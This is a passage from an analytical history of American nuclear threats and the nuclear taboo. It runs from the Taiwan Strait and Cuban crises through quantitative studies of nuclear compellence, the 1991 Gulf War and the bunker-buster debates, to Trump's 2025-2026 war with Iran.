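The United States made its threats in 1955 and 1958 to keep China from taking the offshore islands, so Downes and Glaser class both sets as deterrence. Judged by who held the islands afterward, the threats worked, because the Nationalists kept Quemoy and Matsu. The Nationalists had already lost other islands when Eisenhower made his remark about bullets in March 1955. China captured Yijiangshan, farther north, in January, and the Nationalists abandoned the nearby Dachen Islands in February with American help.

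Deterrence succeeds only if the opponent would otherwise have attacked. The historians Gordon Chang and He Di, who used Chinese sources, concluded in the 1990s that Mao had no plan to seize Quemoy in 1954 and 1955. If they are right, Eisenhower threatened nuclear war to stop an invasion that China was not planning. The danger of war may still have contributed to Zhou's offer of talks at Bandung, but China was also courting Asian governments, and a peaceful gesture suited that purpose.

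In 1958 American nuclear forces in the region went to high readiness, but the bombardment of Quemoy continued for six weeks. It eased after American escorts had helped supply convoys through, which suggests that the conventional response did more than the nuclear signals. By October Mao had also come to prefer leaving Quemoy in Nationalist hands, because its loss would cut Taiwan's last link with the mainland. Eisenhower had doubts about his own threat. In a message to the British foreign secretary, quoted by Burr and Kimball, he conceded that using nuclear weapons meant crossing "a completely different line".

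American pressure in Korea and the Taiwan Strait, including the nuclear threats, was also part of the reason Mao's government decided in January 1955 to build its own atomic bomb.

### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed missile sites that the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba. Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October, demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, and sent the navy to stop further shipments. Two days later Strategic Air Command moved to DEFCON 2, the second-highest level of alert. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

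During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300, by Robert McNamara's later count. The Soviet Union made the larger and more public retreat, which could be taken as evidence that American nuclear superiority decided the crisis. McNamara, Rusk, Bundy and three other former officials rejected this explanation in 1982, arguing that even a small Soviet attack would have been a catastrophe for the United States and that American conventional strength around Cuba had mattered more. They had political reasons to say so while the Reagan administration was building up its nuclear forces. But Marc Trachtenberg, who studied the White House records soon afterwards, also found little sign that superiority had emboldened Kennedy's advisers. He thought it had influenced the Soviet leaders much more.

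Downes and Glaser date Khrushchev's change of mind to the morning of 25 October, before news of DEFCON 2 had reached him. By then he believed that keeping the missiles in Cuba would lead to an American invasion, and he expected an invasion to turn into a nuclear war. Kennedy feared the same thing, and he gave up the Jupiters. Nuclear danger therefore explains much of the outcome. American superiority explains less, though it may help explain why Khrushchev settled for a secret concession in return for a public one.

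### Counting compellent threats

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) argues that nuclear weapons are poor tools of compellence. *Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017), a chapter in their later book, sets out the evidence at length.

The study's dataset contains 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Some threats involved several states, so there are 242 pairs of challenger and target, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in about fifty of them. In each case, one state demanded a material change from another and threatened force, either in words or through actions such as troop manoeuvres. A threat counted as a success only if the target voluntarily met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

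| Comparison | Success with nuclear weapons | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| All challengers | 20% | 32% |
| Challenger alone has nuclear weapons, against all other cases | 16% | 33% |
| All challengers, adjusted for other factors | 29% | 41% |
| Challengers facing a non-nuclear target, adjusted | 24% | 40% |

The adjusted figures account for conventional strength, past conflicts between the two states, the importance of what they were disputing, and shows of force. After adjustment, the overall gap between 29 and 41 per cent could easily be due to chance. Sechser and Fuhrmann therefore conclude that nuclear weapons gave challengers no advantage, rather than that the weapons hurt their chances. The finding held when they compared the sizes of arsenals, left out the years before 1945, or counted partial compliance after limited fighting as success. Nuclear challengers were also no bolder,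 making shows of force in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 74 per cent for other challengers.

Many of the failures involved small demands on weak countries. The United States could not make North Korea return the captured intelligence ship *Pueblo* in 1968, or make Iran release the American embassy hostages in 1979. South Africa, which then had a few nuclear weapons, could not make Lesotho stop helping the African National Congress. There were only ten successes, and Sechser and Fuhrmann find a nuclear threat, even an implied one, in just two of them, Suez in 1956 and Cuba.

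The dataset leaves out demands made by states already at war, so it cannot test the claim about Korea in 1953. The two men examined wartime threats separately, as individual cases.

### Counting crises

In the same journal issue, Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. He studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in 20 crises and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win.

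His theory starts from brinkmanship, in which each side raises the risk of nuclear war until one of them gives up. If winning a crisis is worth V to a state and a nuclear war would do it harm C, then, ignoring everything else, it should stand firm as long as the risk of war is below V/(V + C). For example, if winning is worth 1 to each side, and the harm from war would be 9 for the stronger side and 99 for the weaker side, the stronger side can accept a risk of 10 per cent and the weaker side only 1 per cent. The stronger side would then win crises without anyone firing a weapon.

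The argument depends on how much superiority reduces the damage. Downes and Glaser object that once each side can destroy everything the other values, even after being attacked first, extra warheads change almost nothing. In the formula, C would then be about the same for both sides.

Kroenig's cases come from the International Crisis Behavior dataset, which records crises whether or not anyone made a threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann say that about 85 per cent of its entries contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American transport planes carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The dataset records a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, though neither had demanded anything of the other. It also counts military victories as crisis victories, so it records an American victory over Iraq in 1991.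 Sechser's dataset records the American threat as a failure, because Iraq refused to leave Kuwait and the coalition had to fight.

In an exchange on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig defended the data as well used and widely accepted. He also says his result holds after controlling for conventional strength and selection into crises. But Higgins and colleagues re-analysed his data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found the result "extremely unrobust". It depended heavily on how they coded certain cases and which statistical model they chose. They gave more weight to whether a state could still retaliate after an attack.

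Sechser and Fuhrmann's coding is also open to dispute. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of their book, reports that the political scientist Kyle Beardsley questioned which state they called the challenger. In the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, they treat Kennedy as the challenger, but Khrushchev started the crisis by sending the missiles.

The two studies partly answer different questions. Kroenig asks whether the better-armed of two nuclear states tends to get its way, by whatever means, while Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether nuclear states can get their way by threats alone. But Sechser and Fuhrmann also tested whether superiority helps and found no benefit, so the different questions cannot fully explain the disagreement. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, suggest that nuclear crises work in several ways, which would explain why the findings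 change with the choice of cases. Kroenig's claim in particular rests on 20 crises, which are too few to support much confidence.

### The threats nobody made

Both studies also have a selection problem. States choose which crises to enter and which demands to make, so the cases historians can observe are not a random sample. If nuclear states threaten only stubborn opponents, their threats will often fail even if the weapons frighten everyone else.

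Strong states may also demand more than weak ones. A post on Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 per cent, and both succeed half the time. Their success rates would be identical, but the strong states would gain three times as much.

Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for some of this. Only 51 per cent of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 per cent for other challengers, so the nuclear states were not picking the hardest subjects. A model that estimated both whether a state would make a threat and whether the threat would succeed gave similar results. But neither check measures how much of a disputed territory a state demanded or how determined its opponent was. The reviewers in H-Diplo pointed to selection at an earlier stage, when states decide whether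 to build nuclear weapons. Ambitious states and states with dangerous neighbours are more likely to build them, and those same ambitions or neighbours may lead to harder disputes.

*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), the published version of Downes and Glaser's study, centres its argument on selection. A government that knows its opponent has nuclear weapons takes them into account before entering a crisis. If it enters anyway and refuses to back down, it probably cares a great deal about the outcome, and the size of the arsenals will no longer predict who wins. Sechser and Fuhrmann might therefore have found no effect even if nuclear weapons had influenced every government's decision to enter or avoid a crisis. The arsenals should matter more when a threat comes as a surprise, as it did to Khrushchev, who had expected to finish the Cuban bases before the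 Americans noticed them.

Downes and Glaser also consider only threats that were actually nuclear. They classify only 6 of the about 50 compellent threats by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data as nuclear, and only 17 per cent of Kroenig's cases. Their own list, which includes wartime threats, has ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945. Three succeeded: the American threat to Japan after Hiroshima, the American threat over Cuba, and a Soviet threat to China in 1969.

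With only ten cases, the 30 per cent success rate could change a good deal if historians reinterpreted one of them. Truman threatened Japan after destroying a city, so that case is not evidence of what a threat can achieve without detonation, and excluding it leaves two successes in nine cases.

The Soviet threat is the clearer of the two. After Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on the border in March 1969, Moscow wanted Beijing to reopen talks about the frontier. In June Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear plants, and Mao took little notice. In August Soviet diplomats asked other governments how they would react to a nuclear strike on the plants themselves, and the director of the CIA told reporters about these inquiries. China began evacuating people and industry from its big cities, and in October it agreed to resume the talks, where it conceded nothing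 about the border. Sechser and Fuhrmann call this a "feeble" success, but resuming the talks was what the Soviet Union had demanded.

### When nobody believes the threat

If nuclear threats usually fail because opponents do not believe them, the taboo may limit coercion as well as use. An opponent has less reason to give in if it thinks a president would find a nuclear strike abhorrent or would be deterred by the world's revulsion. The taboo would then give non-nuclear states some protection from blackmail and prevent the United States from extracting some concessions.

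The low success rate against non-nuclear targets fits this idea, since most of those targets could not retaliate, but it does not prove it. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that a nuclear strike is useless for rescuing hostages or taking a city intact, and that the challenger's survival is rarely at stake. In 1999 Serbia had no reason to think that Bill Clinton would use nuclear weapons over Kosovo when he had hundreds of conventional aircraft. A threat against a nuclear opponent can also be unbelievable for reasons unrelated to morality. Goddard and Larkin (2025) recall in *Nuclear Shibboleths* that critics of Eisenhower's policy of massive retaliation thought it would leave a president to choose between surrender and suicide.

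The norm could make an occasional nuclear threat more persuasive. Downes and Glaser note that a leader who makes one despite strong disapproval may convince an opponent that the stakes are unusually high. They also doubt that the norm would reassure anyone facing a nuclear state fighting for its vital interests.

Kissinger wrote in 1956 that open threats had become unnecessary, because every calculation would have to include the Soviet arsenal. If he was right, weaker states may have made concessions that nobody had to demand, and the record of non-use makes nuclear powers look more restrained than they were. Downes and Glaser are sceptical, arguing that a weaker state does better to wait for a threat, since it may never come and there will usually still be time to yield if it does. Large concessions would also be easy to see, and they know of no examples. Their argument is persuasive about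 concessions, but a government that quietly drops a demand or decides against a war may leave no evidence. However, China in 1950 and Egypt in 1973 both attacked despite the other side's nuclear weapons.

During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Kissinger put American nuclear forces on their highest alert since the Cuban missile crisis to keep Soviet troops out of Egypt. It was the last American nuclear alert of the Cold War. According to Burr and Kimball, Kissinger came to think that such threats were becoming too dangerous and too hard to believe. Later presidents still made threats, but usually in vaguer language, as when George W. Bush said of Iran in 2005 that "all options are on the table".

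## Iraq and other non-nuclear adversaries, 1991–2024

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, less than a year after the Berlin Wall fell. The Soviet Union had been Iraq's main arms supplier, but it voted with the United States at the United Nations to condemn the invasion. Richard Cheney, the American secretary of defense, later said he recalled no Soviet warning against using nuclear weapons. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but it had the world's fourth-largest army, biological weapons, and chemical weapons that it had used on Iranians and Kurds.

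During the 1991 war with Iraq, American and allied ships in the Persian Gulf carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons. Tannenwald points out that a small nuclear weapon could have hit massed troops or underground bunkers in the desert without killing many civilians. A president who worried only about retaliation and civilian deaths would have found it easier to justify using nuclear weapons in this war than in any earlier conflict since 1945.

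### Seventeen weapons for one division

In October 1990 Cheney asked General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, what nuclear weapons could do to Iraqi units in the field. According to Time's extracts from his memoir, *My American Journey*, Powell answered that they were not going to "let that genie loose". Cheney agreed but still wanted to know. The resulting analysis showed that seriously damaging one armoured division dispersed in the desert would take "a considerable number" of small tactical weapons. Powell wrote that the results unnerved him. He showed them to Cheney and then had the analysis destroyed.

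In a March 2000 interview for the Miller Center's *Presidential Oral Histories*, Cheney said he had been told it would take 17 nuclear weapons to destroy a division of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. He remembered having to ask several times because Powell did not want to give him the numbers. He also said he had been perfectly prepared to recommend considering tactical nuclear weapons if Iraq used chemical or biological ones, and that he thought the American people would have tolerated it.

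Nobody can now check what yields Powell's staff assumed or how much damage they counted as destruction. But if the estimate of 17 is roughly right, nuclear weapons were less useful in the desert than Tannenwald suggests. A modern armoured division spreads out, and tanks protect their crews from blast, so the problem that planners had failed to solve in Korea and Vietnam remained even without trees and mountains. Powell's first answer is harder to explain by military utility, because by his own account he rejected the idea before he had seen any numbers.

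### What Bush decided and what he let Iraq think

President George H. W. Bush discussed a possible Iraqi chemical attack with his advisers at Camp David on 24 December 1990. Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, quotes the memoir that Bush wrote with Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser. They wrote that nobody proposed using nuclear weapons and that Bush rejected them even as a response to a chemical or biological attack. Cheney could not recall discussing the matter with Bush, although one of his interviewers thought Cheney had been at the meeting.

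The passage does not say why Bush rejected them, but Tannenwald collected remarks from other officials. William Webster, the director of the CIA, said that breaking a 45-year taboo would seem so "appalling" that the government should not consider it. A senior army planner said that "you lose the moral high ground" by using a nuclear weapon. Both were talking about how others would see the United States, which mattered a great deal to a government holding together a coalition of Western and Arab states. John Sununu, Bush's chief of staff, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that." His remark is a stronger expression of the taboo, but Tannenwald seems to have heard it second-hand.

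Bush did not tell Iraq what he had decided. On 9 January 1991 James Baker, the secretary of state, met Tariq Aziz, the Iraqi foreign minister, in Geneva and brought a letter from Bush to Saddam Hussein. Bush wrote that the United States would not tolerate the use of chemical or biological weapons, the destruction of Kuwait's oil installations, or terrorism against the coalition. If Saddam ordered any of them, he and his country would "pay a terrible price". Aziz would not accept the letter, but Baker warned him in person that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons on American troops, the American people would demand vengeance and the United States would remove the Iraqi regime. Baker did not mention nuclear weapons, but he later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that Iraq might face them, a policy he called "calculated ambiguity".

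Bush and Scowcroft wrote that they had avoided even unspoken nuclear threats, which does not fit Baker's account. Other officials went further. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the commander in the Gulf, had secretly proposed telling Baghdad that the United States would answer a chemical attack with nuclear weapons. Cheney told a television interviewer in February that the government did not "rule options in or out", and the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that he hinted Israel might retaliate with unconventional weapons. Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, had warned the previous autumn that a chemical attack would bring a response that would "completely destroy" Iraq, according to the Federation of American Scientists. President François Mitterrand of France, however, publicly rejected nuclear use as barbaric.

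### Did the warning work?

Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons in the war, and several Iraqis later attributed this to the American threat. General Wafic al-Samarrai, the head of military intelligence, said that he and others had told Saddam very clearly that the Americans would reply with nuclear weapons. In 1995, UN inspectors forced Iraqi officials to admit that they had fitted biological warheads to missiles. The officials then said that Bush's warning had stopped them from firing any. Baker said in a 2011 interview, quoted in The Cipher Brief, that Saddam implied much the same after his capture.

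Sagan gives three reasons for doubt. First, by 1995 Iraq wanted sympathy as a victim of Western nuclear threats. Second, Saddam had to explain his restraint to his own officers, and it sounded better to say he had spared the Iraqi people a holocaust than to admit he had feared losing power. Third, Bush had attached the same warning to three acts, and Saddam still ordered two of them, the burning of Kuwait's oil fields and attempted terrorist attacks on American targets, so a nuclear threat could have deterred him from at most one of the three.

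A month before the invasion of Kuwait, when no one had yet threatened him, Saddam told his advisers that the Americans, the British or the Israelis would use atomic weapons against him if the fighting went badly, and that he would have to use his chemical and biological weapons. Iddon quotes the remark from captured audio tapes in *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War*. It shows that Saddam took the danger seriously but saw his own unconventional weapons as an answer to it, and he went ahead with the invasion.

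Klemick's Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Can Iraq Be Deterred from Using Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, concludes that the nuclear threat influenced Iraq only moderately, and that problems with command, supply and munitions also helped keep it from using chemical weapons. American troops had protective suits and had trained in them extensively, while the Iraqis were poorly equipped to fight in their own gas.

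The threat to remove the regime probably mattered more than the hint of nuclear weapons. Baker stated it plainly, Saddam cared about keeping power more than anything else, and the United States had half a million soldiers nearby to carry it out. But historians have only the testimony of Iraqis who had reasons to distort their accounts, so no one can confidently separate the effects of the two threats.

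### The commitment trap

If Saddam had used gas and killed several thousand Americans, Bush would have had to either order a nuclear strike he had already rejected or show publicly that his government had been bluffing.

Sagan calls this a commitment trap. He argues that an opponent judges a threat by the interests at stake, the likely damage from counter-retaliation, the leader's general reputation, the legitimacy of the act, and the harm the leader would suffer by not following through. Making a threat increases only the last of these, so it deters only to the extent that it makes backing down more harmful to the leader. If deterrence then fails, the president is more likely to use nuclear weapons than if he had said nothing. Sagan's example is John F. Kennedy, who warned the Soviet Union in September 1962 against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. In October, once the missiles were there,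 Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said the United States did not care, but that after his warning he had to act.

Bush was somewhat less exposed than this suggests, because he had kept his warning vague. When Iraq burned the oil fields, he was not committed to any particular response, and few people accused him of breaking his word. He could have answered a gas attack by marching on Baghdad and still claimed to have carried out his threat. But after such an attack, with Cheney ready to reopen the question and the public demanding revenge, he might have reversed his private decision not to use nuclear weapons. He had made that decision in December, when he expected to win without them, and he never had to keep it under pressure.

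The memoirs revealed that Bush was bluffing, so a later president who hints at nuclear retaliation may have to be more explicit to be believed. That would make it harder to back out.

### Could the United States have disarmed Russia?

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and Russia could not afford to maintain the arsenal it inherited. By 2006 it had 58 per cent fewer intercontinental missiles and 80 per cent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last days. The submarines made about two patrols a year, down from 60 in 1990, so most of the time all of them were in port. The American arsenal had also shrunk, but its missiles had become much more accurate.

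In *The End of MAD?* (2006), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press concluded from this that the United States was close to being able to destroy Russia's whole long-range arsenal in a surprise first strike, which they called nuclear primacy. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can devastate the other even after being attacked.

They modelled an attack on Russian forces at their normal peacetime readiness. They listed the missile silos, the garrisons of the mobile missiles, the bomber bases and the submarines, and assigned several American warheads to each target. For a silo, the chance that one warhead destroys it depends on two distances. The lethal radius, LR, is how close the warhead must explode, given its yield and the strength of the silo. The circular error probable, CEP, is the distance within which half of such warheads land.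 The standard formula is

P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

If the lethal radius is twice the CEP, P is about 94 per cent. If only 80 per cent of missiles work, the chance falls to 75 per cent. Four such warheads leave a silo one chance in 256 of surviving, so if 200 silos are each targeted by four, there is a slightly better than even chance that at least one survives. Accuracy matters so much because the ratio of lethal radius to CEP is squared. Halving the CEP makes a near miss very rare, while doubling the yield increases the lethal radius by only about a quarter.

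In Lieber and Press's model, the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian missile, bomber base and submarine. This was still true when they assumed that American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate than expected, that the weapons were 70 per cent reliable, or that Russian silos were 50 per cent stronger. They did not claim that a real attack was sure to succeed, or that anyone in Washington was planning one.

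Peter Flory, an assistant secretary of defense, denied that the government was seeking such a capability. The former Russian prime minister Yegor Gaidar warned that the argument had alarmed Moscow and would push it to rearm. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, and Chen Yali replied in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* that no American leader could be confident enough of destroying every Russian nuclear weapon, and that this doubt was enough to deter a first strike. Their point is stronger because the model depends on surprise. A president would be most tempted to strike first during a crisis, when Russia would already have sent its submarines to sea and its mobile missiles into the forests. One submarine that escaped could carry 64 warheads. The arithmetic above also assumes that warheads fail independently, so a fault common to all of them would invalidate it.

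U.S. nuclear primacy, if it existed, weakened because Russia built new submarines and mobile missiles and China began a large expansion of its arsenal. Washington showed no sign of becoming more willing to use nuclear weapons against anyone while Russia was weakest, which is modest evidence that fear of Russia had not been its only restraint. But U.S. officials did not act as if they believed they could disarm Russia, and they had no dispute with it serious enough to justify trying.

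### Afghanistan, Iraq again, and the bunkers

After al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001, Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, declined to rule out nuclear weapons. The war in Afghanistan offered few targets for them because the enemy fought in small groups that moved among villages and caves. Afghan allies with American air support took the cities within weeks. The United States lost the war twenty years later to an enemy that was still too dispersed to target with nuclear weapons. In 2017 the US Air Force dropped the largest conventional bomb it had ever used in combat on a tunnel complex there. Its force was equal to about 11 tons of TNT, less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb's. President Donald Trump said in 2019 that he could win the war in a week but did not want to kill 10 million people. He did not mention nuclear weapons, and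 the remark was partly a boast, but he gave the deaths as his reason for holding back.

When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, George W. Bush's government expected to face chemical weapons and was again vague about how it would respond. William Arkin, a military analyst, reported in January that planners were studying nuclear strikes to reach bunkers too deep for conventional bombs and to prevent or respond to an Iraqi attack using unconventional weapons. Baghdad fell in three weeks, and Iraq turned out to have no such weapons ready to use.

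Deep bunkers were the one kind of target against which officials repeatedly considered using nuclear weapons. In April 1996 Harold Smith, a Pentagon official, told reporters that a new version of the B61 nuclear bomb could destroy a suspected chemical plant that Libya was building under a mountain at Tarhuna, and that no conventional weapon could. The United States had signed protocols to a treaty for a nuclear-free Africa that same month, and the Pentagon soon denied that it planned to attack the plant with nuclear weapons. The new bomb, the B61-11, entered service in 1997, but it penetrates only a few metres of soil. The 2001 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy that leaked in March 2002, said that nuclear weapons could be used against targets able to withstand non-nuclear attack.

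The Bush administration then asked Congress for money to study a Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, an existing high-yield bomb in a stronger case that could dig into rock before exploding. A bomb that explodes even three metres down sends far more of its energy into the ground, so it hits a buried bunker with as much shock as a surface explosion 15 to 25 times larger. Rumsfeld argued that without the penetrator, a president who had to destroy such a bunker would have only bigger and dirtier weapons.

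In 2005 a National Research Council committee confirmed the advantage but found that no penetrator could go deep enough to contain the explosion and its fallout. Depending on the place and the weather, the weapon could kill from a few thousand people to more than a million. Opponents also argued that the exact location of a bunker's rooms was usually unknown, and that the weapon might scatter stored germs or chemicals instead of destroying them.

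Congress funded the first two years of the study but refused further money in 2004, and the administration abandoned it in October 2005. The decisive opponent was David Hobson, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funded nuclear weapons. He thought the United States could not ask other countries to forgo nuclear weapons while designing new uses for its own. With this argument about precedent, he prevailed over a president of his own party. But the United States gave up little military capability, since Congress left the B61-11 in service and the Pentagon turned to a very heavy conventional penetrator instead.

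### Promises with exceptions

In 1978 the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unless they attacked it or its allies together with a nuclear power. It repeated the promise in 1995, with the same exception, to help persuade other governments to extend the treaty. The policy of calculated ambiguity contradicted this promise. As Sagan points out, the United States was promising never to threaten these non-nuclear states while hinting that it might respond to their chemical weapons with nuclear ones.

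The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review removed much of the contradiction. It said the United States would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and complied with it. If one of them used chemical or biological weapons, it would face a devastating conventional response. The review also said it was in every nation's interest that the record of non-use "be extended forever". Baker thought the change was a mistake because he believed his own threat had worked in 1991.

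The promise had two large exceptions. The government reserved the right to revise it if biological weapons became more dangerous. The promise also did not protect states in breach of their obligations, and in practice the United States decides for itself which states those are. At the time, they were Iran and North Korea. Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, said that all options were on the table for such states.

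Joe Biden's 2022 review kept the promise to compliant states. For all others, it left a narrow range of cases in which nuclear weapons might deter a non-nuclear attack with "strategic effect". Biden had favoured declaring that the only purpose of American nuclear weapons was to deter or answer nuclear attack, but the review called this too risky for now, given the damage rivals could do by non-nuclear means. It also said that the United States relied on its superior non-nuclear forces to deter Iran as long as Iran had no nuclear weapon. That policy held through 2024, though officials were drafting new guidance in 2026.

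These promises limit who may be a target, and they make a violation more embarrassing. A taboo would not need exceptions for countries whose governments fall out of compliance with the treaty. Iran's people were no more guilty than anyone else when their government did so, so the policy looks more like an inducement to stay in the treaty than a belief that nuclear attack is wrong.

### Better weapons or a better norm

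Many soldiers and officials would say that no norm is needed to explain this restraint. In their view, the United States no longer needed nuclear weapons against non-nuclear opponents because its accurate conventional weapons could destroy almost anything. Cheney said in 2000 that with a few cruise missiles he could shut down any country for a time. Powell said the army did not need nuclear weapons. In September 1991 Bush withdrew almost all American tactical nuclear weapons from the army and from ships, an idea Powell recalled the president approving in ten minutes. Cheney opposed the withdrawal at first, but in The Cipher Brief's *Remembering Brent Scowcroft's Accomplishments on Arms Control*, Scowcroft recalls that Cheney changed his mind, saying "the military utility is gone."

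The history of the bunkers supports this substitution argument. In 1996, 2001 and 2003, planners considered nuclear weapons for the few targets that conventional bombs could not reach. They would not have done so if officials had thought nuclear weapons unthinkable. No president used a nuclear weapon on a bunker, but none fought a war that depended on destroying one.

Tannenwald accepts that the Americans did not need nuclear weapons in 1991, but replies that this assumes such weapons are a last resort, which is what has to be explained. An army that regarded them as ordinary would use whichever weapon was cheapest or quickest, without first exhausting the alternatives. She also argues that the alternatives exist partly because of the stigma, since governments that did not want to use nuclear weapons had to buy something else. That is plausible for NATO, which spent heavily on conventional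 forces to avoid an early nuclear decision. But precision weapons would have been worth buying anyway, because they save aircraft and crews and do not contaminate ground that one's own soldiers have to cross.

The timing also somewhat weakens the substitution argument. By the air force's counts, fewer than one in ten of the bombs it dropped on Iraq in 1991 were guided, compared with about two-thirds in 2003. The coalition won the Gulf War mostly with unguided bombs and tanks, and when Bush made his decision in December 1990, nobody knew how easy victory would be.

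The wars after 1991 are mostly weak evidence of how much pressure a norm could withstand, because the United States was either winning or slowly losing to enemies it could not find, and its survival was never in question. How officials behaved when someone raised the subject of nuclear use is better evidence of a norm. In 1945 the doubters had to justify themselves, whereas Cheney, as secretary of defense, had to ask repeatedly for a simple calculation, and the country's senior military officer destroyed the answer.

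### If the bomb gets smaller

The accuracy that made nuclear weapons unnecessary could also make them more acceptable. A warhead that lands close to its target needs much less yield. It can explode high enough to produce almost no fallout and may kill few people outside the target. In 1991 two scientists at Los Alamos, Thomas Dowler and Joseph Howard, proposed weapons for use against countries like Iraq, including one with a yield of only 10 tons. Congress responded in 1993 by banning work towards new warheads below five kilotons, and repealed the ban ten years later.

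In *The Nukes We Need* (2009), Lieber and Press estimated that attacking China's missile silos with high-yield warheads would kill millions of people, while accurate low-yield bombs exploding in the air could destroy the same silos and kill fewer than a thousand. They thought such weapons would deter better because opponents would be more likely to believe a threat that was easier to carry out. The United States has since put a warhead of several kilotons on some of its submarine missiles, and fitted a guided tail to a version of the B61 bomb whose lowest yield is reportedly about 300 tons.

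Tannenwald recognizes that this is a danger to her theory. If people object to nuclear weapons because they kill civilians indiscriminately, much of the objection does not apply to an accurate bomb with a 300-ton yield. Meanwhile, conventional war has caused deaths that do not carry the same stigma. In 1991 coalition aircraft wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and large numbers of civilians later died from disease and a lack of clean water and medical care. Someone could fairly argue that a few very small nuclear explosions over tanks in the desert would have been the lesser evil.

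Schelling's convention would hold up better against that argument than a rule against killing civilians, because it covers even the smallest nuclear explosion. But to follow it, a president would have to give up a weapon that might save lives in the current war in order to preserve the convention for other wars. Since 1991, no president has faced that choice in a war the United States was in danger of losing.

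## The war with Iran, 2025–2026

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and President Donald Trump had to decide whether to join. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and one of its main uranium enrichment plants, Fordow, lay inside a mountain. Trump's government was also openly impatient with restraint in war. Pete Hegseth, his secretary of defense, promised "maximum lethality" and complained of "stupid rules of engagement".

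### Fordow, June 2025

The *Guardian* reported that Trump was not considering a tactical nuclear weapon for Fordow and that nobody had presented him with that option. On 19 June an unnamed official told Fox News that none of the report was true and that "none of the options are off the table" (Common Dreams, *Alarm as White House Says Trump Has Not Ruled Out Dropping Nuclear*, 2025). The official had an obvious reason to keep Iran guessing, and George W. Bush had used almost the same phrase about Iran twenty years earlier. The official's denial is therefore poor evidence that anyone had proposed a nuclear strike.

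Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, thought the word "tactical" was misleading. For a target like Fordow, he wrote, the United States would use the B61-11 penetrator, with a yield of 300 or 400 kilotons, at least 20 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists expected intense fallout. Destroying a deep bunker requires a large explosion close to the ground, so the argument that small, accurate nuclear weapons might spare civilians does not apply well to such targets.

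American bombers instead dropped 14 Massive Ordnance Penetrators, conventional bombs weighing 30,000 pounds each, on Fordow and another enrichment site at Natanz. It was the first time anyone had used the weapon in combat. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told members of Congress that the storage tunnels at Esfahan were too deep even for these bombs, according to a CNN report cited by the Arms Control Association. American forces therefore attacked the tunnel entrances, which made the tunnels harder to get into but did not destroy them. Iran's stockpile of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far short of the 90 per cent usual in weapons, survived.

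### "A whole civilization"

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war. An Israeli strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran attacked American bases, Israeli cities and installations in the Gulf, and obstructed shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the region's oil passes.

Trump gave Iran until the evening of 7 April to reopen the strait. That day he wrote on social media that "a whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again" if it refused. Vice President JD Vance said that the Americans had "tools in our toolkit that we so far haven't decided to use" and that Trump would use them if Iran did not change course. Many people took these remarks to mean nuclear weapons, since it is hard to see how conventional bombing could end a civilization in a night. The White House replied on X that nothing Vance had said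 implied this, and called those who thought so "absolute buffoons", according to Middle East Eye's *White House denies it is considering using nuclear weapons in Iran* (2026). The post did not explain what Trump had meant.

Within hours, Trump announced a two-week ceasefire. Iran's foreign minister accepted it but insisted that ships coordinate their passage with Iran's armed forces (Davenport 2026, *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall*). Trump therefore got less than he had demanded, as leaders who make compellent threats usually do. His threat also drew broad international criticism, including from Pope Leo XIV.

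### Four refusals

On 23 April, a reporter asked Trump whether he would use a nuclear weapon against Iran. Trump asked why he would, when the United States had already "decimated" the Iranians "in a very conventional way", and added, "A nuclear weapon should never be allowed to be used by anybody" (Hunnicutt and Shakil, 2026, *Trump says US will not use nuclear weapon in Iran war*). The State Department posted a video of the exchange the next day.

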